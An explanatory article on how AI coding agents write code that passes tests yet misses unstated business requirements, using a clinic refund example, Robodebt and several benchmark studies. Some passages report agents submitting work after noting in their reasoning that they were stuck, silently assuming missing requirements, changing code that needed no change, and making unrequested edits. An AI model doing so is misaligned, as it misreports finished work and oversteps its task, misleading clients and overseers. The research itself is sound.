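# Correct code, wrong requirement: how AI-written software passes its checks and fails the people it was built for

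## What a business needs, what is written down, and what the code does

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that deals with what a system must achieve for its stakeholders, who include the clients who pay for it, its users, the staff who work with it, its regulators and anyone whose data it holds. Its practitioners have long known that a program can run without a fault and still fail these people. In *The meaning of requirements*, Michael Jackson (1997) distinguished programming errors from failures in which the computer performs correctly and the software satisfies its specification, "but the results are not what was intended".

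That second kind of failure matters more now that coding agents are taking over the work of writing code. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, writes and runs code, and carries out multi-step programming tasks. In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, 31% of developers reported using one. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that a smaller follow-up in April 2026 put the share at 59%. An agent often receives its task as a sentence or two of ordinary language and has to fill in whatever is left out.

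### A cancellation button

Suppose a group of clinics asks a coding agent to "let patients cancel an appointment and get their money back". A visit costs 80 euros. The agent adds a button and, behind it, code that amounts to this:

```
def cancel(appointment):
    appointment.status = "cancelled"
    refund(appointment.payment, 80)
```

The agent also writes a test, a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The test books a visit for next week, cancels it, and passes after checking that the visit is no longer on the calendar and that 80 euros have been refunded.

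But the clinics work by three rules that nobody wrote down. A patient who cancels at least 48 hours ahead gets a full refund, one who cancels 24 to 48 hours ahead gets half, and one who cancels later gets nothing. Only the patient and the staff of the clinic where the appointment is booked may see or cancel it. Only clinicians may see the reason for the visit.

Under the refund rule, the code pays the right amount to a patient who cancels a week ahead, 40 euros too much to one who cancels 30 hours ahead, and 80 euros too much to one who cancels two hours ahead. No error message appears, and the patients who gain have little reason to complain. The test missed this because it used a case in which the wrong rule and the right rule give the same refund. The three lines also don't check who is cancelling, so unless another part of the system does, a stranger with a valid appointment number could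 cancel someone else's visit. And if the agent adds a notice to the front desk that copies the whole appointment record, the notice will include the reason for the visit.

### Building the product right, and building the right product

A business requirement is something that must be true in the world once the software is in use, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A specification is a written statement of how the software must behave, meant to satisfy the requirements. The code is what the computer executes. Tests run the code on selected inputs. In a review, a person or another program reads the code and judges it. Reviewers usually see the code as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that needs approval before joining the main codebase.

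Requirements and specifications are easy to confuse because both state what somebody wants. Jackson distinguishes them by where they apply. Requirements concern the environment, the part of the world that the machine is supposed to affect. For the clinics, that includes patients, bank accounts and the empty half-hour in a doctor's morning after a late cancellation. The machine interacts with this environment only at a few shared points, such as a click, a clock reading or a refund order to the payment company, and a specification covers only those points. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* illustrates the difference with an automatic handbrake. The requirement is that the brake releases when the engine speeds up, while the specification is that the controller sets one variable to "off" when another is "up".

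Engineers check software separately against what is written down and what the business needs. Slides from UC Irvine that draw on a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm describe the first check, verification, as "Am I building the product right?" and the second, validation, as "Am I building the right product?" In the clinics' case, verification means comparing the code with the written request. The request mentions cancelling and money back, and the code does both, so it passes. Validation means finding out whether the result works for the clinics, and the code fails that check.

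Boehm's formal definition of validation, as quoted in the slides, measures the finished software against the "software requirements", so software can pass even if someone wrote those requirements down wrongly. Under NASA's software handbook, engineers also check that the documents define the right behaviours. The clinics need this broader kind of validation because their own request was incomplete. It also requires someone who knows the trade. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a mapping of the research literature, describes requirements validation as highly dependent on such knowledge.

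### The formula of Zave and Jackson

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson put the whole relation into one line. By Zave's own account the idea matured in their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". The usual notation is:

D, S ⊢ R

D stands for domain knowledge, the facts about the world that hold whatever the software does. S is the specification and R the requirement. The sign ⊢ means that what is on its right follows from what is on its left. If the facts in D are true and the program behaves as S prescribes, then R must be true in the world. Jackson, who writes E for environment instead of D, adds the strict condition that R must follow from the other two with no further knowledge of the environment. A clinic manager who reads "refund on cancellation" may supply the 48-hour rule from memory without noticing, but knowledge supplied this way does not count under the formula.

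For the refund rule, let *h* be the hours of notice that a patient gives.

- R: the patient gets back 80 euros if *h* ≥ 48, 40 euros if 24 ≤ *h* < 48, and nothing if *h* < 24.
- S: when someone enters a cancellation, the program works out *h* from its clock and the stored start time, and orders the matching refund.
- D: the clock and the stored time are right, the payment company pays what the program orders, and the cancellation reaches the program at the moment when the patient gives notice.

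With all of this in place, R follows. According to *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of university lecture slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), when such an argument fails, at least one of three things is wrong: the requirement is incorrect or unreasonable, the system does too little, or its builders assume too little about the environment. Any of these could cause trouble for the clinics even if the code met its specification exactly.

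The specification may be wrong. Someone who knows the rule might write it down as "full refund up to two days before the visit", counted in calendar days. A patient with an appointment at 9:00 on Wednesday then cancels at 17:00 on Monday. The patient has given 40 hours' notice and should get 40 euros back, but the program follows the specification, counts two days and refunds 80.

The domain knowledge may be wrong. Suppose a patient with an appointment at 9:00 on Tuesday cancels by voicemail at 9:00 on Saturday, 72 hours ahead. The receptionist enters the cancellation at 10:00 on Monday. The program calculates 23 hours' notice and refunds nothing, as specified. The error comes from the last assumption in D, which does not hold for people who cancel by phone.

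The requirement itself may also be wrong. Suppose the manager is asked what the button should achieve and says that patients who cancel should get their money back, and someone records that as R. The specification, code and tests all follow correctly from R, and so does the formula. But the clinics lose 40 euros on every cancellation with 24 to 48 hours' notice and 80 euros on every later one. Logic can't reveal the mistake, because it is in R itself, the statement that the reasoning is meant to prove.

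False assumptions about the world are especially dangerous because the reasoning built on them can still be valid. Godfrey and colleagues describe an airliner whose software allowed reverse thrust only while sensors detected turning wheels. The designers had assumed that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving along the runway. On a wet runway the wheels slid instead of turning, the software blocked the pilot's command, and the plane overran the runway. Van Lamsweerde, who identifies the incident as an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw, writes only that this assumption might have caused it.

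### Robodebt, a failure without AI

Misunderstandings of this kind also happen without language models. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used an automated process to recover supposed overpayments of social security benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps. The process took a person's annual income from tax office data, divided it evenly across the year's fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Where the average was higher, the agency invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If they could not, it demanded repayment.

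A student might earn 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing in the other half, when she draws benefits. Her yearly income is 13,000 dollars, an average of 500 a fortnight. She truthfully reported zero income for the 13 fortnights on benefits, but the process counts 500 dollars as undeclared in each of them.

In the formula, D contained the false statement that people on benefits earn the same amount all year round. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert witness to the later public inquiry pointed out that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and for students in particular, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The scheme also missed a requirement written in the law. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's summary, the inquiry found that averaging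 did not comply with the method of calculating income under the Social Security Act 1991 and that its results were frequently inaccurate. The rollout had implementation problems too, but a flawless program would have produced the same unlawful debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a government statement, counts more than 500,000 victims. After a class action, the government reduced the affected debts to zero in 2020, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

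In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and it continued until the government's own Solicitor-General advised otherwise in September 2019. One department had received advice in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled the Ombudsman and another misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Robodebt is therefore a poor example of how honest misunderstandings arise, but it does show a limit of verification. Comparing the program with its rule would have revealed no error, because the problem could only be found by comparing the rule with the Act. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended, among other things, that agencies document the basis for their assumptions and that business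 rules and algorithms be open to independent experts.

### The intent gap

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) examines what AI changes. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader would keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4. Another would remove every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. A typical model produces the first version without comment, so a user who meant the second gets a tidy program that does the wrong thing.

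The gap is as old as programming, and Lahiri gives two reasons why AI widens it. First, agents write code faster than people can review it, so a shrinking share of code gets careful review. Second, the code compiles, reads well and often passes a few tests, and he thinks this appearance of correctness makes its errors harder to spot than those in hand-written code. He offers no measurements for either claim. The clinics' three lines at least fit the second, because a developer who had never heard of the 48-hour rule would find nothing odd in them.

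Lahiri proposes turning intentions into statements that a machine can check against the code. He concedes that only the user can tell whether such a statement is correct. More computing power can greatly speed up verification, but validation still requires someone to ask the clinics.

### Where a person can stand in the loop

A human in the loop is a person who must approve or correct the AI's work at set points. There are five natural points for this, and the person sees different things at each one.

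| Point | What the person sees | What that reveals at the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Their own wording, and any questions the agent asks | The notice periods, if the manager thinks of them |
| Plan | The steps the agent proposes before it writes code | A step such as "refund the full price", with no mention of notice |
| Action approval | A command or file access for which the agent wants permission | Whether the agent may open the patient database, but not who gets a refund |
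| Code review | The changed lines and their tests | The fixed sum of 80, but not the rule it breaks |
| Acceptance | The running software | A wrong refund, if somebody tries a late cancellation |

Some experienced developers begin overseeing an AI agent before it writes any code. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits before the first prompt, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, so the interviews are better evidence of what expert users can do than of what most users do.

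Approving an agent's actions and reviewing its code protect against different things. Wu and colleagues stress that a command can delete data, and a file read can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the finished code. In their survey of 203 developers who use agents, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Conversely, a person could study every command the agent ran at the clinics and learn nothing about refunds.

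How much reviewers catch depends on what they know about the business as well as how closely they look. Plans, commands and pull requests usually go to a developer, who may know no more about the clinics' customs than the agent does. The manager knows those customs well but is normally involved only in making the request and in acceptance testing, which decides whether the delivered software does what the client asked for.

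Vibe coding removes most of these points. The term comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Lahiri describes the practice as saying what you want in plain language, accepting the code with little or no review, and forgetting "that the code even exists". The person who was once the author, and then the supervisor, becomes a consumer. Field research cited by Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers rarely work this way because they do not trust code from a single attempt. A clinic manager who cannot read code has less choice. She can type the request, book a visit for next week, cancel it and see 80 euros refunded. She knows the 48-hour rule well, but she will see no sign that the program lacks it unless she thinks to test a cancellation at short notice.

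## Requests that leave requirements out

The clinic manager's request was already incomplete when the agent received it. A missing purpose and a vague word call for different questions. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested how well coding agents clarify a task by making clear programming problems unclear in three ways: removing the goal so that only the background remained, removing premises (the conditions and limits on which the right answer depends), or replacing a precise term with a vague one. Requests for business software also leave out domain conventions, the rules of a trade that experts take for granted and that the code itself does not reveal.

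### Four kinds of gap in one request

Lahiri's request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers can illustrate all four. The word "duplicates" is ambiguous, and in Python each of its two readings takes one line:

```
list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))                    # 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4
[n for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1]   # 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 3, 4
```

The request leaves out the goal, which would settle the matter. If the numbers identify customers, someone who wants to send each customer one letter needs the first line, and someone looking for customers who have ordered only once needs the second. The request also leaves out a premise, which is whether the result must keep the original order. If the list held patient records instead of numbers, a receptionist would know that two entries with the same name and different birth dates belong to two people. This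 is a domain convention that can't be worked out from the word "duplicates".

The clinics' request has gaps of every kind.

| Kind of gap | What the request leaves open | A question that would bring it out |
|---|---|---|
| Missing goal | Why the clinics want online cancellation | What should happen to the freed appointment? |
| Missing premise | The notice periods | Does the refund depend on how late the patient cancels? |
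| Ambiguous term | Whether "cancel" means deleting the appointment or marking it | Do you need a record of cancelled visits? |
| Domain convention | Who may see the reason for a visit | Is any part of the record off limits to the front desk? |

The kinds overlap. The 48-hour rule is a missing premise for the agent and also a convention so familiar to the manager that she didn't think to mention it.

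Gaps like these cause most attempts to fail, even on small problems. In the ClarEval experiments, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote correct code for 89% of the clear tasks but only 9% of those made vague or incomplete. It did worst on tasks with vague terms, getting 6.7% correct, against 9.8% for missing goals and 10.4% for missing premises. The differences are small, but most of the eleven coding agents in the main test also needed more turns of conversation to clear up a vague term than to recover a missing fact. Li and colleagues conclude that agents readily detect missing information but have trouble recognising that a word in the request, such as "fast" or "clean up", is too vague to act on.

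### Noticing, looking, asking, assuming

An agent has to notice that a requirement is missing before it can ask about it. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ambig-SWE* with 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. They gave each agent either the full report or a summary from which another model had removed most of the detail, and told it that it could ask questions if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the summaries, and Qwen 3 Coder asked nothing about any of them. When the instructions described questions as critical to success, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly distinguished full reports from summaries 89% of the time, but Qwen 3 Coder still asked nothing, and Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly every report, whether full or summarized.

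Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and the gaps were fairly obvious. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) used gaps that were harder to see, with three to five planted in each of 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database questions. Of the gaps, 42% were missing values, 36% ambiguous requests and 22% contradictions, such as a query about northern Californian schools that names southern ones. Most gaps become apparent only once the work has begun. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" may seem clear to an agent until it searches the racing database and finds no definition of "quick". On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data, and 11% when it had only the task description.

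Agents did badly on these tasks even when they could ask a simulated colleague questions. Given three attempts and all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks and 69% of the software tasks. When it had to find the gaps and ask about them, it solved 39% of the database tasks and 9% of the software tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5% on the database tasks and from 67% to 2% on the software tasks. The test is strict, because an agent can't pass a task without resolving every gap in it. Trinh and colleagues suggest that agents did worse on the software tasks because so much of software engineering is general practice. An agent knows a common way to do almost anything and uses it. Refunding the full price is a common way to handle a cancellation, so an agent may see no need to ask what the clinics do.

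An agent that does notice a gap can look for the answer in the codebase, which reduces the number of questions it has to ask. In Ambig-SWE, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked roughly four questions per task, while Qwen 3 Coder asked straight away and needed six to learn about as much. But code shows what a system does today, and a new feature usually needs a rule that the system doesn't have yet. The clinics' payment code might show that a refund can be any amount, but not how much each patient is due. Exploration can also mislead an agent. In HiL-Bench, agents settled on the wrong table or column in a confusing database, or followed cross-references through a large codebase to a plausible but wrong implementation.

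Models fail to ask useful questions about missing requirements in several ways. In HiL-Bench, the GPT models seldom asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked often on the database tasks, but its questions were too broad, and only 36% were about a real gap in the request. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

If the agent neither finds the answer nor asks for it, it assumes one, and nothing in the finished code shows that it did. Trinh and colleagues point out that ordinary coding benchmarks reward this, because an agent that guesses correctly scores the same as one that checked. Guesses also tend to work better on public code. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw Qwen 3 Coder fill in missing details of well-known open-source projects from its own knowledge, which it almost certainly couldn't do for the refund policy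 of a private group of clinics.

An agent may even assume that the code needs changing when it doesn't. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports about faults that had already been fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Depending on the model, the agents changed it in 35 to 65% of cases. Some never tried to reproduce the fault, and others found that it was gone but made a change anyway. Telling GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the fault before changing anything reduced the share of cases in which it left the code alone from 60.5% to 47.5%. Also telling it that it could stop if there was nothing to fix raised the share to 88.5%. More reasoning time made no significant difference.

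However, Gloaguen and colleagues also tried that instruction on code with an incomplete or wrong fix, which still needed work. GPT-5.4 mini left such code unchanged in 77% of cases without permission to stop and in 94% with it. The wording of a prompt can make an agent more or less likely to act, but it doesn't teach the agent to recognize whether the code needs changing.

### SWE-Clar: 100 commissions and a simulated client

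*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is the most thorough test of asking clarifying questions with recent models. Its 100 tasks come from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace that employs several of the researchers. Each job had paid at least 4,000 dollars in total. From the recorded messages between client and freelancer, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, identified the requirements that mattered for delivery, including some that emerged only from context. These requirements were the basis for 512 questions with reference answers, three to seven for each task, and a set of acceptance tests. Two reviewers with industry experience checked that the requirements, questions and tests agreed.

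The coding agent starts with an incomplete request and some project files. It questions a client, played by the model GPT-5.6 Luna, which has the complete requirements. The agent can read the files and ask any number of questions, but it can't build anything yet. When it has finished asking, the researchers freeze what it has learned and start two separate runs from that point. In one run, the agent builds the software and passes the task only if the software passes every acceptance test. In the other, it answers questions about the requirements, and a judge model gives one point for a correct answer, half a point for an incomplete one and nothing for a wrong one.

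The researchers keep the runs separate because a question can reveal what it is meant to test. For example, an agent asked which cancellations qualify for a refund learns that some may not. Separate runs also let the researchers distinguish an agent that misunderstood a requirement from one that understood it but wrote faulty code.

| Model | Tasks passed (%) | Score on requirement questions (%) | Wrong answers on fully disclosed requirements (%) | Correct answer but failing code (% of all requirements) |
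|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 87.5 | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 84.0 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60 | 84.3 | 4.9 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57 | 78.1 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55 | 81.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54 | 76.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 49 | 76.9 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49 | 71.8 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39 | 73.2 | 2.9 | 7.8 |

GPT-6 Astra passed the most tasks, 67 out of 100. Its lead over Claude Opus 5 is well within the margin of error, since Astra's 95% interval runs from 58 to 76 and Opus 5's from 53 to 72. Astra also helped build the tasks and tests, which may have given it some advantage.

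A task fails if even one requirement is broken. Astra satisfied 88.5% of the individual requirements. If its failures were spread at random, it would pass a task with five requirements about 54% of the time (0.885⁵). It did better than that because its failures clustered in certain tasks, but the share of tasks in which it met every requirement, as some clients need, was still much lower than 88.5%.

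### How much asking helped

To find out what the questions were worth, Li and colleagues ran two of the cheaper models under three conditions. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of tasks without any contact with the client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it received the complete requirements at the start. The arithmetic is:

- gap between no contact and complete requirements: 75 − 6 = 69 points
- gain from asking: 49 − 6 = 43 points
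- share of the gap that asking closed: 43 / 69 = 62.3%

Luna lost the remaining 26 points because it had to find the requirements itself. Even with the complete requirements, it failed 25 of the 100 tasks, and asking the client questions couldn't have prevented those failures. GLM-5.3 Flash scored 5% without asking questions, 39% with asking, and 71% with the complete requirements, so asking closed 34 points of the 66-point gap, or 51.5%.

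With complete requirements, Luna's 75% is also higher than the 67% that Astra reached by asking. The sample is too small to prove that Luna is better under these conditions, but it cost far less in the standard test, about 10 cents a task compared with $5.39 for Astra. A client who can write down what she needs may gain more from doing so than from paying for a stronger model.

Much of the loss occurred in the conversation with the client. When the agents stopped asking, the client had fully stated only 34 to 54% of the requirements missing from the original request, depending on the model. Agents could work out some of the rest from the project files, so their scores on the questions are higher than these percentages.

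Agents' failure to ask was a much bigger problem than misunderstanding a full answer. Once the client had stated a requirement in full, agents usually understood it. They still gave wrong answers for 2.8 to 6.4% of these requirements and incomplete answers for another 2.4 to 14.9%. Astra gave about 8 wrong answers on 249 requirements.

Some requirements got lost even later. For 6.1 to 7.8% of all 512 requirements, the agent answered the question correctly but its code failed the matching test. In one task, Luna explained that malformed historical data should raise an error, whereas a valid but empty history should return empty results. But its program first converted any input into a list, which turned a malformed empty input into a valid empty list, so the error never appeared. An agent at the clinics could likewise explain the 48-hour rule correctly and still get it wrong in the code. Its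 code therefore needs to be tested even when its explanation is right.

These figures may not carry over to real clients, because a model played the client. It had every requirement in front of it and was always available, yet its first answer was sometimes wrong. A separate instance of the same model reviewed its 4,418 replies and sent back 561, and 46% of those went from wrong to right. A clinic manager has no complete list of requirements and no reviewer, and she may change her mind. But she might mention the 48-hour rule without a prompt, while the simulated client had instructions to answer only what was asked. The coding agents also had instructions to clarify critical details, so Luna's 49% doesn't show what it would do for a client who never told it to ask.

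### Before the code or during it

Li and colleagues also let the two cheaper models keep asking questions while they coded. Luna then passed 26% of tasks instead of 49%, and GLM-5.3 Flash passed 13% instead of 39%. Both models also scored lower on questions testing their understanding of the requirements. The researchers suspect that the agents confused outdated assumptions with new answers, but did not test this directly.

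Other studies also find that agents lose track of requirements that arrive bit by bit. *SWE-Interact* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., 2026) simulated a developer who starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's work and adds requirements one at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51% of 75 tasks when it had the full specification at the start and 27% when it worked with this developer. The researchers then used a model to diagnose 287 failed attempts. About a third of the causes it identified were technical mistakes, another third were requirements that the developer had stated but the agent never built, and about 14% were misinterpretations and bad assumptions. In *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang et al., 2026), agents built whole projects from vague descriptions, and those that uncovered more of the hidden constraints did not necessarily pass more tests.

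This need not conflict with HiL-Bench, where most gaps appeared only during the work. The agents in SWE-Clar could read the project files before they finished asking questions, and many of the gaps in HiL-Bench appear through reading. Both results are consistent with an agent that explores first, then asks, and only then writes code. Some contact with the client should probably continue after that, because in the original Upwork conversations, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange and the rest came up later.

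### The case against constant questions

If unasked questions are so costly, an agent could simply ask about everything. But every question interrupts someone, and people delegate work partly to avoid interruptions. On a long project the client may not be there to answer. Trinh and colleagues argue that an agent with fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand, and their scoring reflects this. Suppose a task has five gaps and the agent finds four of them with 50 questions. Its recall, the share of gaps it found, is 80%. Its precision, the share of questions that hit a gap, is 4 out of 50, or 8%. HiL-Bench combines the two in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either figure is low:

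2 × 0.80 × 0.08 / (0.80 + 0.08) = 14.5%

The number of interruptions also depends on how the agent groups its questions. In ClarEval, GPT5-Coder tended to put related questions into one message and got the missing details after 1.5 turns on average. Qwen2.5-Coder, which needed 2.4 turns, would ask about the type of data, wait for the answer, and only then ask about the sort order. A grouped message takes longer to read, but a busy manager can answer it in one sitting.

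A more serious objection to asking clients questions is that they often don't know the answers. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this by removing information from bug reports. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer. Good questions were about things the user could see or do, such as sharing an error message, while bad ones were about the program's internals, such as the order in which its components run. As the number of questions grew, the share of answerable ones fell and the success rate levelled off. Even GPT-5 asked answerable questions only 37% of the time.

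Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask fewer and better questions. A separate coding agent solved 22.4% of the tasks without clarification and 41.6% with the full reports. It solved 35.6% with GPT-5's questions, which averaged 5.1 per task, and 36.8% with CLARITI's, which averaged 3.0. When they left out the part of the training that rewarded answerable questions, the result fell to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. They think useless exchanges clutter the information the coding agent has to work with.

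The evidence thus favours a few well-chosen questions over many. But it comes from simulated users, and none of these experiments measured a real client's irritation or lost time. Bug reports also differ from the clinics' request. Error messages were the most useful information for fixing faults, but a cancellation button that hasn't been built yet has none. The need to ask about things the person can observe still applies. A clinic manager can say what happens when a patient cancels the evening before a visit, but probably not how the payment system should handle a repeated refund order. If she struggles with an abstract question, the agent can show her a few worked examples to approve or reject.

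Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that identified a gap in the request and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. The model also received a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of typical gaps.

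### Making a model check its own reading

Some misreadings need no client to correct them, because the answer is already in the text. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap between User Intent and LLM*, propose a method for these cases called REA-Coder. It works in a loop:

1. The model turns the written requirement into a list of up to 20 questions with reference answers, covering matters such as the purpose, the inputs and outputs, and the constraints.
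2. It answers the questions from the requirement and compares its answers with the reference answers. Where they differ, it adds a clarification to the requirement.
3. It writes code from the clarified text and runs the public tests.
4. If a test fails, the method hides key phrases of the requirement and has the model reconstruct them from the code alone. A wrong reconstruction suggests that the code does something other than what the text demands, and the loop starts again, up to ten times.

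One task asked for the number of bonds between each pair of three atoms, in the order first and second, second and third, third and first. The model interpreted the chemistry puzzle correctly but printed the last two numbers in the wrong order. The quiz did not detect this error, but the reconstruction did, because the order the model inferred from its code did not match the order in the task's text.

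Across four models and five sets of programming problems, REA-Coder beat all eight methods that the researchers compared it with. With the quiz alone, DeepSeek-v3.2 solved 73% of one set at the first attempt, up from 66%, and the full loop brought it to 82%. Removing the reconstruction step usually hurt results more than removing the quiz. The full method takes more computing time. With DeepSeek-v3.2, it used about 26 times as many tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, as a direct request for code.

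These were mostly competition problems, which are meant to state everything a solver needs. The method's reference answers come from the same text and model, so it can correct a careless reading but can't supply a rule that nobody wrote down. Suppose the clinics' specification contains the 48-hour limit but the code counts calendar days. If a test fails, the model may hide the limit and reconstruct it from the code as "two days before the visit", and the mismatch exposes the error. With the manager's original request, the model would hide "get their money back", read code that refunds 80 euros, and easily reconstruct the phrase, so no mismatch would appear.

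## Why code can pass its tests and still be wrong

When a coding agent reports that it has finished a task, its main evidence is usually that the tests pass. Most coding benchmarks rely on the same evidence. But passing tests prove only that the code works in the cases tested, and only if the tests' expected results are right.

### What a pass proves

Let P(x) be the program's output for an input x, and R(x) the output that the requirement calls for. A suite has a finite number of inputs, x₁ to xₙ, each with an expected output, e₁ to eₙ. The suite passes if

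P(xᵢ) = eᵢ for each of the n inputs.

The software meets the requirement if

P(x) = R(x) for every input that can occur.

A program can pass its tests and still be wrong for two reasons. The tests may omit an input that the program handles incorrectly, or a test's expected output may differ from what the requirement calls for. Adding tests helps with the first problem, but not with the second if the new expected outputs come from the same mistaken source.

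In the clinics' refund code, x is the number of hours' notice. Suppose the agent writes three tests instead of one, at 72, 60 and 50 hours.

| Hours' notice | Test expects (euros) | Rule requires (euros) | Code refunds (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 50 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 30 | no test | 40 | 80 |
| 10 | no test | 0 | 80 |

All three tests pass, and their expected outputs are right. But like the agent's first test, they only cover cases where a flat refund and the clinics' rule give the same result, so a hundred more tests above 48 hours would also pass.

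Choosing inputs at random would be better, though not reliable. The week before a visit has 168 possible notice periods in whole hours, from 0 to 167, and the flat refund is wrong for 48 of them. Three random tests would all miss the fault 36% of the time (120/168 cubed), and ten would miss it about 3% of the time. Random tests are much less likely to catch a smaller mistake. If a programmer who knows the rule writes "more than 48 hours" instead of "at least 48 hours", the code is wrong for only one of the 168 values, and ten random tests miss it 94% of the time. A tester who knows the rule needs only four tests, at 48, 47, 24 and 23 hours, to check both limits.

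Developers often measure a test suite by its coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, but coverage doesn't reveal missing code. One test gives the clinics' cancellation code full coverage because the lines that should handle late cancellations don't exist.

### Where the expected answers come from

A test oracle is any source that gives the right output for a given test input. Finding a trustworthy one is known as the test oracle problem.

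Suppose someone sees that the suite has no test for late cancellations and adds one at 30 hours. Because the request was for patients to get their money back, they set the expected refund to 80 euros. The faulty code passes this test, while code that follows the clinics' rule refunds 40 euros and fails. A developer or agent who trusts the suite will then change the correct code until it refunds too much. A wrong expected output can therefore do more damage than a missing test, which wouldn't lead anyone to change correct code.

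For some programs, a good oracle is easy to find. A new sorting routine, for example, should give the same results as an old one that works. For the refund rule, the oracle is a person who knows how the clinics treat their patients. A test whose expected output is copied from what the program currently does will pass even if the program is wrong. A model that writes both the code and the tests can also put the same misreading into both.

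In spring, European clocks go forward by an hour on a Sunday morning. If a patient has an appointment at 9:00 the next day and cancels at 9:00 on Saturday, that is 48 hours' notice by the clock, but only 47 hours pass. The rule doesn't settle whether the refund is 80 euros or 40, and even the clinic manager may not have an answer ready. Whoever writes the test for this case has to get a decision from the clinics first.

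### What tests seldom check

Tests mostly check that something happens when it should. Checking that something can't happen, such as a stranger cancelling a patient's visit, requires a different kind of test, in which the tester attempts the forbidden action and expects the software to refuse. A request for a cancellation button wouldn't prompt anyone to write that test.

Features that work separately can also go wrong together. Suppose the clinics already let patients move an appointment online at any time. A patient who can't come tomorrow moves the visit to next month, cancels it a minute later with weeks of notice, and gets 80 euros back. The tests for moving and cancelling are all correct, and they all pass. A system with 20 features has 190 pairs of features, and few teams write tests for every pair.

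Tests can also miss code that breaks a project's conventions. The clinics' developers may send every refund through one function that also records it in the accounts. If the agent's code requests a refund directly from the payment company instead, the patient receives the right amount and the test passes, but the refund is missing from the accounts at the end of the month.

Finally, an agent may make changes nobody asked for. While adding the button, it might tidy up the code that sends appointment reminders and break it. If no test covers the reminders, the tests will still pass.

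### Stronger tests for the same code

Researchers can estimate how much wrong code gets through by retesting code that passed with a better test suite. Most of this work uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task gives an agent an issue (a bug report or request) and the code from before developers resolved it. The agent writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The grader then runs the project's existing tests and the ones the developers added with their own fix.

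*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, whereas a benchmark needs tests that distinguish right from wrong among all the fixes an agent might try. One task asked for a change in how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. That program's launcher accepts only text, so the official fix converts the password to text first. The only password in the test was "secret", which is already text, so twenty-five patches passed without the conversion. They would fail for a password stored as a number.

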